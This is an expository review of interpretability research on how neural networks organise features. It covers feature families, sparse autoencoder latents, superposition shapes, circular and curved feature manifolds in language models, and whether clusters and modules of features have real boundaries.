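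A family of colour-contrast detectors comes closest to the ice-cube diagram. Each detector responds to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, so the family varies in both hue and orientation. Swapping the two hues has the same effect as turning the detector by 180 degrees, so a grid of six hues and eight orientations would have 48 combinations but only 24 different detectors. Olah and colleagues arrange these units in a grid but don't say how many combinations are missing.

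### Tokens and languages

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) hopes that feature families will make the huge number of features in language models manageable, much as a large database is understandable because its entries follow a structure. One of his examples is a group of units that each seem to respond to one token in one language. For instance, a model might have one unit for "die" as a German article and another for "die" as an English verb.

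These features could be arranged in a table with a row for each language and a column for each token. If every cell had its own feature, each row would be a complete set of tokens, and the set would repeat with only the language changed, as a hypercolumn repeats with only the position changed. If cells were missing at random, the researcher's method might have failed to find those features. If most of the missing cells were rare combinations, the network had probably learned common combinations one at a time, without copying a set. Some cells would have to be empty in any case, because many tokens hardly ever occur in some languages. Olah mentions these units without counting the combinations, so they are evidence of a family with two variables but not of a complete or repeating set.

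The same question arises for one token in different contexts, where the number of rows can depend on the SAE. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on the same 512 units of a small language model. They describe feature splitting, where several latents in a larger dictionary replace one in a smaller dictionary. If a small dictionary had one latent for "the" and a larger one had separate latents for "the" in mathematics, legal documents and fiction, the table would gain rows without any change in the network. A repeating set that appeared at only one dictionary size would therefore fail the test of agreement.

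A network could also represent every combination without a separate feature for each one. It could add a direction *u* for the token to a direction *v* for the language:

$$a_{X,Y} = u_X + v_Y.$$

If each feature were the sum of a token direction and a language direction, 1,000 tokens and 20 languages would need 1,020 directions instead of 20,000. The French row would be an exact copy of the English row, shifted by *v*<sub>French</sub> − *v*<sub>English</sub>. Any two tokens in any two languages would form the four corners of a parallelogram, so searching for parallelograms tests for this kind of repetition.

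### The search for parallelograms

*The Geometry of Concepts* describes such a search among the SAE latents of Gemma-2-2b, a small open language model. The researchers subtracted each latent's direction from every other and used a clustering program to group similar differences. They were looking for "crystals", their name for parallelograms and trapezoids. Four directions form a parallelogram if *b* − *a* ≈ *d* − *c*, and a trapezoid if the two differences point the same way but have different lengths. Their first search found mostly noise.

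To find out why, they examined the model's own activations in an early layer instead of latents, using pairs of words with known relations, such as Austria and Vienna, or Switzerland and Bern. Even these rarely formed good parallelograms. Several earlier papers had pointed out that the well-known example of man, woman, king and queen is not an accurate parallelogram either.

Word length was part of the problem and accounted for the largest share of the variation. Going from "Austria" to "Vienna" shortens the word by one letter, while going from "Switzerland" to "Bern" shortens it by seven. The two differences are therefore far apart along the direction for length, even if they match in the step from country to capital. The researchers called such directions distractors, and could not find a clear linguistic meaning for some of them.

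They removed the distractors with linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions that best separate the groups of differences relative to the spread within each group. The differences for each relation then formed much tighter clusters, and the parallelograms and trapezoids were much clearer.

Some of this improvement was bound to happen, because the method starts with word pairs already known to share a relation and chooses the directions that make those pairs look alike. A stricter test would choose the directions using some word pairs and look for parallelograms in others. The improvement also concerns the model's activations, so it does not overturn the noisy result for SAE latents. A parallelogram is only a two-by-two piece of a table, and showing that a whole set repeats would require the same shift to work for every column. At a larger scale, the study found "lobes" of latents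 that tend to be active in the same documents, but the lobes it describes differ in content and don't repeat a common set.

### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

The clearest case of repeating groups with boundaries comes from networks much simpler than Gemma or InceptionV1. In 2022, a team at Anthropic trained small "toy models" to squeeze a list of feature values *x* into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it:

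$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

Column *W*<sub>i</sub> of the matrix *W* is the direction for feature *i*, and *b* is a list of constants. The researchers invented the features, so they knew exactly what the network had to represent. In the main experiments, each feature was usually zero, varied independently of the others and counted equally towards the error.

When there were more features than dimensions, the feature directions often formed small regular shapes, including opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Each shape had its own subspace, perpendicular to the others, so features interfered only with those in the same shape.

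The team measured how much room each feature gets with

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i\cdot W_j)^2},$$

where *Ŵ*<sub>i</sub> is *W*<sub>i</sub> scaled to length 1. The denominator includes the feature itself, so a feature that is perpendicular to all others has *D* = 1, a dimension to itself. In a triangle of unit vectors, each feature has a cosine of −1/2 with the other two, so *D* = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. Three features then share two dimensions. The other shapes work the same way:

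| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Share for each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |

Such packing works because features are rarely active together. In an opposite pair, activating one feature produces a negative value for the other, which ReLU turns into zero. If both are equally active, they cancel out and the network loses both. But if each is active on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on only one input in 10,000 on average. In the pentagon, activating one feature also produces a positive value for its neighbours, which a small negative constant in *b* can remove.

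*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the separation with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, while heads and tails form an opposite pair along a line perpendicular to it. The five shares add up to 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3, so the features use all the available room. Ivanov and colleagues prove that when a toy model is full in this sense, each feature lies in a single eigenspace of the matrix *WW*<sup>⊤</sup>. An eigenspace is a set of directions that the matrix stretches by the same factor, here 3/2 for the triangle and 2 for the pair. Features in different eigenspaces are always perpendicular.

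Two separate triangles have the same factor, so they belong to one four-dimensional eigenspace. Finding the boundary between two copies of the same shape therefore requires examining the angles between the features.

These groups clearly pass the boundary test, and a network can contain many groups of the same shape. But the three features in a triangle are not values of one property. When all features are independent and equally important, any three could form a triangle, and swapping features between groups would not change the error. The groups share an arrangement, but they do not repeat a set of contents the way hypercolumns do.

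### Do the shapes survive realistic data?

Real features are rarely independent or equally important, and even small departures from the toy model's assumptions change the shapes. When the Anthropic team made one of five features rarer than the others, the pentagon became distorted. When they made it rarer still, the pentagon gave way to two opposite pairs, and the network stopped representing the rare feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), notes that the original work treated its detailed list of shapes as tentative. It adds that a related toy model with a different objective favours one large shared block where the ReLU model forms small shapes.

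*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of correlations between features. They began with 12 artificial features arranged in a cycle, so that neighbours tended to occur together. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a ring. With six to ten, it formed opposite pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature its own dimension. Correlation alone therefore does not destroy the small groups, but they appeared only when the network had an intermediate number of dimensions.

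Prieto and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage, and the network had to reconstruct that list from far fewer dimensions. With 200 dimensions, related words such as names or sports terms formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when they added weight decay, a common penalty on large weights.

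The clusters form because overlap can help when words tend to occur together. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members were too rare to get nearly independent directions. The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but in 81 per cent of the passages containing it, the other words improved the reconstruction. Overlap doesn't help in this way in the toy model, because its features occur independently.

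Weight decay strengthens the effect because it penalizes the sum of squared weights, which is smaller when words share directions. If each of 10,000 words has its own direction of length 1 and ReLU filters out the interference, the squared lengths add up to about 10,000. If the network keeps only the 200 strongest patterns of co-occurrence, the total is 200.

The network used both strategies at once. By Prieto and colleagues' criterion, a purely linear method could recover the 522 most frequent words at 800 dimensions, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear step such as ReLU. Those 4,073 words did not necessarily form pairs or triangles. The network only had to copy its input, so the experiment leaves out most of what a language model does.

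Features do not need to form separate groups, even when they are independent. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) studies arrangements with no internal boundaries, where the feature directions are spread through the whole space and any two overlap by the same amount. It proves that a network of the toy model's form can still identify which features are active, as long as few enough are active at once.

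Different arrangements of features can give the same shares. Six features in three dimensions could form three perpendicular pairs, with each feature having a share of 1/2. They could also lie along the six lines that join opposite corners of an icosahedron. Any two of those directions have a cosine of about ±0.45, whose square is 1/5, so each feature's share is 1/(1 + 5 × 1/5) = 1/2 again. A researcher who found many features with a share of 1/2 in a language model would still have to check which features overlap before calling them pairs.

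Language models provide some indirect evidence for the spread-out arrangement. If feature directions are spread about evenly, the average squared overlap between two of them is one divided by the number of dimensions, and one toy-model theory predicts that the model's error should fall in the same proportion. Shi and colleagues review a comparison of open language models in which error was inversely proportional to width (the number of dimensions) raised to the power of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted power of 1. That comparison treats each token as a feature and measures overlaps only in the output layer, so small perpendicular groups could still exist elsewhere. But Prieto and colleagues note that researchers who have examined language models' features directly have found rings and clusters of related features instead of regular polytopes.

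## Are feature families made of separate items or continuous curves?

Researchers usually use an SAE to find rings of related features in a language model, and an SAE can output only separate latents. Eight latents in a ring could therefore come from eight separate features, or from one quantity that the network represents along a continuous curve and the SAE has cut into eight pieces. Researchers call such a curve, or a similar surface, a feature manifold. The difference matters because the tests of completeness and repetition both involve counting the members of a set, which is impossible if the features form a continuous curve.

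### Cutting a circle into pieces

Suppose a network represents the hour of the day as a point on a circle with a radius of 1. An SAE has *n* directions of length 1, evenly spaced around the circle, and for simplicity it may use only one at a time, at full strength. It then replaces every point with the nearest of *n* fixed points. The worst case is a point halfway between two of them, at an angle of π/*n* from each. Two points on the circle separated by an angle φ are 2 sin(φ/2) apart, so the worst error is

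$$2\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2n}\right).$$

The worst error is about 0.39 for 8 directions, 0.20 for 16 and 0.10 for 32. Each doubling roughly halves it, and no value of *n* stands out. Turning all the directions by the same angle doesn't change the worst error. The number of pieces and where they begin therefore depend on the dictionary, not on the circle.

A real SAE can combine latents, so four directions (up, down, left and right) are enough to rebuild every point exactly. A larger dictionary can still lower the penalty on activity. If the penalty is the sum of the activations and the two nearest directions are active, the penalty for a point halfway between them is 1/cos(π/*n*). That is 1.41 for 4 directions, 1.08 for 8 and 1.01 for 24.

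In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points from such a circle. With 4, 8 and 24 latents, the SAEs' directions spread around the circle, and each latent became active on its own arc. Adding latents kept reducing the training loss slightly until there were dozens. On some higher-dimensional spheres, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents.

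Their worry was that an SAE might spend its latents on a few common curves and miss rare features. In their model, the *i*-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to *i*<sup>−(1+α)</sup>, and the loss on a manifold with *n* latents is proportional to *n*<sup>−β</sup>. If β is smaller than α, the number of features that an SAE with *N* latents discovers grows only as

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

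With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, both within the range of rough estimates, doubling the dictionary size yields about 62 per cent more features. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features because so many of the latents went to a single very common manifold.

The problem largely disappeared when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, and the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. This is probably because a latent with a fixed threshold covers a wider arc when the signal is stronger, so latents that divide the circle neatly at one strength overlap at another. Real features also vary in strength, but Michaud and colleagues leave open whether SAEs for real networks waste latents in this way. Very fine cutting would produce many latents with a nearly identical neighbour, but they found few in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

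Calling a feature family "continuous" can mean three things. The quantity itself may be continuous, like orientation but unlike the day of the week. The network's representation may be continuous, so that points between two values occur and later layers treat them as intermediate. Or the SAE may have created boundaries between latents that don't exist in the network. None of these implies the others. A network could represent temperature with separate features for cold, warm and hot, and it could represent the seven days of the week on a circle.

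### Seven days on a circle

Language models represent the days of the week on a circle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for such structures in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped SAE latents whose directions had a high cosine similarity, then rebuilt the model's activations using only the latents in one group. They examined the results with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. One group in GPT-2 represented the days of the week in order around a circle. Others represented the months and the years of the twentieth century.

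A two-dimensional cloud of points could show two independent features plotted together, such as latitude and longitude, rather than a single feature. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible only if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are independent or that never occur together. In practice, they measure irreducibility by degree. In the version published in 2025, they report that every choice of axes left at least 0.95 bits of shared information between the two coordinates of the weekday points. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined score. Most of the other high-scoring groups had no obvious interpretation, so it is unclear how common such circles are.

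To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems. Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 has both circles but solved only 8 and 10, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

They then changed the day inside Mistral and Llama without changing the text. They fitted a linear map from the activations at the weekday's token to the positions

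$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right),$$

where α numbers the days. For each problem, they moved the point for the original day to the position of another day and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. If the later layers read the day from the circle, the answer should change to fit the new day. In the early layers, this shifted the scores of the possible answers almost as much as replacing the entire activation vector at that token. A plane found from SAE latents in layer 8 of Mistral worked nearly as well as the fitted one, and it worked much better when they applied both to layer 6.

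This circle represents seven discrete items, the days of the week, so the family has seven members whatever the size of the dictionary. The circular shape comes from the distances between the days. If each day had its own perpendicular vector of length 1, any two days would be 1.41 apart. On a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are 0.87 apart and days three steps apart are 1.95 apart, so the arrangement encodes the order of the week, including the step from Sunday back to Monday. It also allows the next day to be calculated from any day by the same rotation of about 51 degrees.

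Whether the representation is continuous depends on what lies between the seven points. Engels and colleagues found almost nothing there in ordinary text. When they tried phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", the points in layer 30 of Mistral moved towards Sunday and Tuesday respectively. In a separate test, they placed the activation at 100 angles and 21 distances from the centre, and the model's answer depended mainly on the angle. Mistral can therefore produce intermediate points, and it responds in an orderly way to artificial ones. But the two tests used different layers, so they don't show that the model calculates with the intermediate points it produces.

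Bhalla and colleagues moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, and the probabilities of the related words changed smoothly. This is weaker evidence for a continuous curve than it seems, because a network's output usually changes smoothly along any short path through activation space, even one between two unrelated features. The angle test is more informative because moving around the circle takes the model through the other days in order.

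### Counting characters in a line

The most detailed study of a feature manifold, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. People do this by eye, but the model has to do it from tokens alone. The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and the model predicted the breaks well by the third line.

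Gurnee and colleagues found ten latents that track the number of characters since the last line break. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, and the next from about 45 to 65. The ranges overlap, and they get wider as the count rises. Gurnee and colleagues compare these latents to curve detectors in image models and to place cells, which fire when an animal is at a particular spot.

To see what the ten latents were approximating, the researchers averaged the model's activations separately for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variation. Rebuilding the activations from the ten latents alone gave nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the latents' directions. We would expect such kinks if the SAE joins a few fixed points with nearly straight segments.

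The curve also affects the model's predictions. In one prompt, the last line was 42 characters long and the next word was "aluminum", which would not fit. The researchers changed the apparent count to *c* by replacing one average with another:

$$a_{\text{new}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c.$$

Here *a* is the original activation and μ<sub>c</sub> is the average activation for a count of *c*. Making this change within the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. Removing those dimensions from an early layer worsened the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break.

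Some of the model's attention heads, which select token positions by taking products of vectors, depend on the curve being bent. These heads rotate the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The product is then large when the line of text is nearly full and small otherwise. If the counts and widths lay along straight lines, the product would grow as they grew, with no peak near the end of the text line.

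A bent curve also keeps the counts distinct while using few dimensions. Giving each of 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions, while placing them all along a single direction would either crowd them together or require very long vectors. Gurnee and colleagues show that the best compromise is a curve that ripples through a few dimensions, and that it approaches a space-filling curve as the demands on it increase. The cortical sheet in the elastic net folds through the space of stimuli in a similar way, although this comparison is an inference.

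Character counts are whole numbers, so this is another discrete quantity with a curved representation. But averages alone cannot establish that the representation is continuous. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) warns that a curve through averages does not show that individual tokens lie near it. Suppose the model had only ten separate states and switched between them at slightly unpredictable counts. Around the count where a switch typically happens, some tokens would be in one state and some in the next, so their average would lie between the two. The averages would then trace a path through the ten states even though no token was between them. Against this explanation, two or three neighbouring latents are typically active at once, including on the last word of the "aluminum" prompt, as they would be for a token between two of the SAE's fixed points.

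### A curve that the calculation ignores

A representation can be curved without the curve mattering to a particular task. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger number in 2,000 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. In layer 13, the representations of the numbers lay along a curve, but changing the activation along one straight direction was enough to change which number the model chose.

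A head in the next layer copies the first number to the position of the second, where the model adds the two together:

$$x = v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2).$$

The numbers are *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub>, and their directions, *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub>, are nearly perpendicular. Each function *f* converts a number into a distance along that number's direction. All the pairs therefore lie in a plane, which takes up only two of the model's 3,584 dimensions, and a straight line across the plane separates the pairs in which the first number is larger from the rest.

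The difference from Claude's line counting is probably due to the task. A product that peaks when one quantity is just below another helps a model detect that case, whereas finding the larger of two numbers requires only a comparison along a line. A researcher who finds a curve must therefore still test whether a given calculation uses it.

Qwen also divides the range of numbers into pieces even without an SAE. Some units in layer 14 compare the two numbers only within a limited region of the plane, and units in layer 15 combine these local results into an overall answer. Hindupur and colleagues identified six such units in each layer, and holding all twelve fixed greatly weakened the effect of changing the numbers. Here the input varies along straight directions, but the network's own units split up the comparison, so pieces found in a network are not always artificial.

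### Who chose the pieces?

Judging from the circle calculation, a larger dictionary should cut a curve into more pieces, but this mostly did not happen in Claude. Gurnee and colleagues compared three dictionaries of different sizes and found count latents with very similar ranges in each, including the same gradual widening. They suggest that the start of the line anchors the pieces, since a count cannot go below zero. A circle has no such starting point. The agreement between dictionaries makes the ten pieces a repeatable description of the curve, but it doesn't show that the model itself uses ten separate pieces.

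Even there, some latents split, with three covering roughly the same range of 20 to 45 characters. One was active for all line widths, another was more active for wide lines, and the third was more active near the end of the line. These latents mix the count with a second variable, so they should not be counted as extra pieces of the curve.

The choice of SAE mattered more in Llama 3.1 8B. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on one layer and plotted which latent was most active at each point in the space around the weekday circle. All five separated the days, but with different borders. One type, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents, divided the space by angle, while another, which penalises the sum of activations, divided it with straight cuts. The model was the same, so the differences between the borders came from the SAEs.

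The same SAEs needed many more latents to rebuild a curve than the curve had dimensions. A circle, for example, fits in two dimensions, so a few latents could in principle rebuild it. Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution, a mixture of latents that respond to small stretches of a curve and latents that respond to much of it. For the years, some latents followed the last digit, so they were active every ten years, and others marked the decade. Bhalla and colleagues liken the smooth, overlapping responses to the tuning curves of nerve cells, citing Hubel and Wiesel among others.

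### Are latents stable units?

Feature splitting affects ordinary categories as well as curves. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, it split into three latents, for letters, digits and encoded text. One might hope that features would stop splitting once a dictionary was large enough to reach the network's basic features.

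Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this hope in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be divided further. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of these latents improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction of the activations, so they carried information it had been missing. Others duplicated information the smaller SAE already had, and made the reconstruction worse unless the researchers first removed similar latents.

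The larger dictionaries contained combinations as well as finer parts. When Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first one's latents, a latent for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The training penalty favours such combinations because they allow fewer latents to be active at once. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small SAE could use six latents, two of which would be active for a blue square. A larger SAE could use nine, one for every combination, so that only one would be active at a time.

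Those nine latents would pair every colour with every shape, like the compartments of the ice-cube drawing, although the network has only two separate properties. They would fail the test of agreement, like any other set that appears at only one dictionary size.

Latents can also change when the dictionary stays the same size. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data and compared each SAE with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. They counted a latent as recovered if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the same latent in the other SAE. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2 per cent of latents were recovered with 5 million tokens and 29 per cent with 50 million. For another type, the figure rose from 28 to 47 per cent. The SAEs trained on less data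 still reconstructed the model's activations nearly as well as the reference did, so accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee reproducible latents.

More data does not remove the problem entirely. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, in the same order, from different random starting weights. About 52 per cent of the latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in 5 per cent or fewer. With 10 billion training tokens, around 8 per cent were still unstable. Switching off the stable latents affected the model's predictions much more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. Most of the stable latents disappeared in a GPT-2 with random weights, so stability partly reflects what the model has learned.

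A defender of SAEs can reply that comparing individual latents is the wrong test, because two dictionaries can describe the same plane with different directions. Bhalla and colleagues give this as a natural explanation for unstable latents, and Gerasimov and colleagues tested it with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had unrelated directions, and 20 shared a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. In GPT-2, the unstable latents from different SAEs also occupied much the same part of activation space.

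However, that part of the space is very large. By their measure, the unstable latents spread over 59 to 65 per cent of the available dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable ones. In the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, that is 450 to 500 dimensions. The fact that this part of the space recurs shows that the unstable latents are not pure noise, but it does not identify hundreds of small planes, each with its own circle.

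A simple circle would not produce unstable latents by this test. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of up to 45.6 degrees. With four or more evenly spaced directions in the plane, every direction is within 45 degrees of one of them. Rotating the whole set would change which values each latent responds to, but every latent would still count as having reappeared. On the weekday circle, where neighbouring days are 51 degrees apart, a latent could shift by most of a day and still pass. The unstable latents must therefore come from something else, such as mixtures with other features or higher-dimensional manifolds, and some of the stable ones may be less alike than the figures indicate.

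## Do groups of features have real boundaries?

Clustering programs will divide any set of features into groups. Many also score the grouping, and a high score is easy to mistake for evidence of modules.

### Cutting a ring

The usual score for a graph, a set of nodes joined by links, is called modularity, or *Q*. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses the standard formula, here with *s*<sub>i</sub> for the total strength of node *i*'s links:

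$$Q = \frac{1}{2W}\sum_{i,j}\left(w_{ij} - \frac{s_i s_j}{2W}\right)\delta(c_i, c_j).$$

The strength of the link between nodes *i* and *j* is *w*<sub>ij</sub>, and *W* is the total strength of all links. The last factor is 1 if the two nodes are in the same group and 0 otherwise. *Q* is therefore the share of link strength that falls inside groups, minus the share expected if the links were random.

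Take a ring of *n* nodes, each linked to its two neighbours, and cut it into *k* equal arcs. The cuts break *k* of the *n* links, so a share of 1 − *k*/*n* stays inside the arcs. A random link would have both ends in the same arc with probability 1/*k*. Therefore

$$Q = 1 - \frac{k}{n} - \frac{1}{k}.$$

For 100 nodes and 10 equal arcs, *Q* is 0.8, and no other number of equal arcs scores higher. But the ring is the same all the way round, so moving every cut along by one node gives ten different groups with the same score. If the nodes were detectors for 100 line orientations, the program would divide a continuous family into ten modules.

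*The Communication Map of a Transformer* applied the score to GPT-2's attention heads, linking two heads if at least one of three communication channels between them passed a selection step. The main graph had 133 heads and 717 links. A clustering program found five groups of 19 to 38 heads, with a *Q* of 0.283. The best division of a random graph with that many nodes and links would also score about 0.28, by a standard approximation that ignores differences in link strength. A continuous graph can score much higher. If each of the ring's 100 nodes is linked to the five nearest on either side, the ring has about as many links per node as GPT-2's graph, and cutting it into five arcs gives a *Q* of 0.65.

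The GPT-2 groups were fairly stable across ten runs from random starts. Nine runs gave five groups and one gave six. Agreement with the first run averaged 0.84, with a minimum of 0.67, on a scale where 1 means identical groups and 0 means chance agreement. All five induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text, were grouped together in every run. But these runs repeat one method on one graph, so they are a weak test of agreement, and they don't test whether the groups have boundaries.

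### What would show a boundary?

The most direct evidence of a real boundary is a drop in similarity at the group's edge. The ring has no such drop, because neighboring features on opposite sides of a cut are as similar as neighbors on the same side.

Agreement between methods, dictionary sizes or training runs is easier to find than a gap between groups, because two methods that share a starting point may divide a continuous arrangement in the same place. This may have happened with the character-count latents in Claude.

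Researchers often compare their clusters with those in a shuffled version of the network. Shuffling destroys gradual structure along with any modules, so a network without modules can still score higher than its shuffled version. A ring with ten links per node, for example, has no modules, but its modularity is 0.65, compared with about 0.3 for a random graph. A fairer comparison would be an artificial network whose features vary just as smoothly but have no borders between groups.

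Removing a group of features can show whether it does a separate job, but doing a separate job doesn't prove that it has a border. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) describes double dissociation as the gold standard in neuroscience. In a double dissociation, damage to one part impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a second part does the reverse. A continuous family of orientation detectors can also produce this result. Removing the detectors near vertical would impair the detection of vertical lines and spare horizontal ones, and removing those near horizontal would do the opposite. To find a border, researchers also have to test the cases in between and check whether the damage stops abruptly or fades.

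### Lobes

*The Geometry of Concepts*, the study that searched for parallelograms among SAE latents, also grouped latents into larger "lobes." The researchers ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2b and recorded which of about 16,000 latents in layer 12 were active in each block of 256 tokens. They then used a clustering program to group latents that tended to be active in the same blocks, without using the latents' directions.

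With two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose lobe split mainly into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers. The researchers chose the number of lobes, so these results don't establish how many there are.

They tried five measures of co-activity, which can give very different values for the same pair of latents. Suppose two unrelated latents are each active in 1 per cent of blocks. The simple matching coefficient is the share of blocks where both are active or both are inactive, which is 0.98. Jaccard similarity is the number of blocks where both are active divided by the number where at least one is, which is 0.005. The phi coefficient, which is the correlation between the two latents' activity across blocks, is 0. All five measures still produced a lobe for code and mathematics.

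The researchers then tested whether the lobes occupy different regions of activation space. They compared the lobes with clusters based on cosine similarity, and trained a simple classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its direction. For lobes found with the phi coefficient, the match with the cosine clusters was 954 standard deviations better than with shuffled labels, and the classifier did 74 standard deviations better than with random directions. Chance cannot explain these results, but standard deviations don't measure how closely the lobes match the regions. With so many latents, even a loose match would be far outside the range of chance.

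Groups of latents can also occupy different regions without having a border between them. Suppose the latents formed an even gradient from code to prose, with neighbours pointing in similar directions and active in similar documents. If we cut the gradient in the middle, a classifier could predict almost every latent's half from its direction, much more accurately than it could from random directions. The study compared the lobes with chance, not with such a gradient. The lobe for code and mathematics therefore passed a limited test of agreement, but the study did not test whether it has a boundary.

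### Components that change answers

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) built much smaller groups that run through several layers of the same model. For each prompt, such as one asking for the capital of China, they took the five most active latents at each token in each layer. They linked two latents in adjacent layers if their activations correlated above 0.9 across the prompt, and discarded latents that are active on more than 1 per cent of ordinary text. They counted each set of latents that remained connected as a component.

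To test the components, Deng and colleagues switched some off and strengthened others. They asked the model for the language of China, switched off the China component and strengthened the one for Nigeria. The model answered "English", which is correct for Nigeria. They could also change the relation, for instance from a country's language to its capital, or change both at once. The average success rates were:

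| Task | New concept | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changing verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For countries, using only the most influential latent for each concept or relation gave 83, 83 and 75 per cent. The rest of the group therefore adds to the effect, but one latent accounts for much of it.

Switching off the components for one country and fact left the model's accuracy at 100 per cent for other combinations of country and fact, and at 93 per cent for translation. Switching off the verb components affected other tasks more, lowering accuracy to 73 per cent on countries, 64 per cent on translation and 63 per cent on other verb questions. When the researchers tried to make the model give the past tense of "sink", it sometimes answered "sought" or "slid". They suggest the component may stand for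 words beginning with *s*.

The borders of these components depend on the cut-offs of 0.9 and 1 per cent, and a cut-off will create gaps even in a continuous arrangement. A prompt also has only a few dozen tokens, and two latents active only on the same single token are perfectly correlated whatever they represent. The country components do separate jobs, but a gap at their edges has not yet been shown.

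The results on agreement are mixed. The main China component was identical for questions about the capital and the currency, but the researchers chose and combined components by hand, with different rules for different tasks. When they replaced the SAEs with transcoders, which imitate what a layer computes, the success rate for translation was only about 27 per cent. The components also differ in design, since China's spans nearly all the layers while Nigeria's is concentrated in the early and middle ones.

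### Clusters in the weights

SAE latents depend on the SAE, but a network's own weights do not. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, turned image networks into graphs, with units as nodes and the sizes of the weights as link strengths. (In convolutional networks, each node was a whole channel.) They divided each graph into 12 groups, *X*<sub>1</sub> to *X*<sub>12</sub>, and scored the division with the normalised cut:

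$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{\text{cut}(X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}.$$

For each of the 12 groups, the n-cut takes the total link strength of the group's units and finds the share that leads outside the group. It then adds up these shares, so dividing it by 12 gives the average. For 12 random groups of equal size, the average would be about 92 per cent.

Filan and colleagues tested six large networks trained on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. Each was easier to divide into groups than at least 99 of 100 versions with shuffled weights, but the differences were small. In VGG-16, 65 per cent of the average group's link strength connected it to the rest of the network, compared with 68 per cent after shuffling. In ResNet-50, the figures were 34.4 and 34.9 per cent. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier paper on smaller networks, described those networks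 as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

The result also depended on the type of network and the number of groups. Small fully connected networks usually beat their shuffled versions when divided into 4, 7, 10 or 12 groups, but never when divided into 2. After pruning removed up to 90 per cent of the weights, none of 40 small convolutional networks beat all 50 of its shuffled versions.

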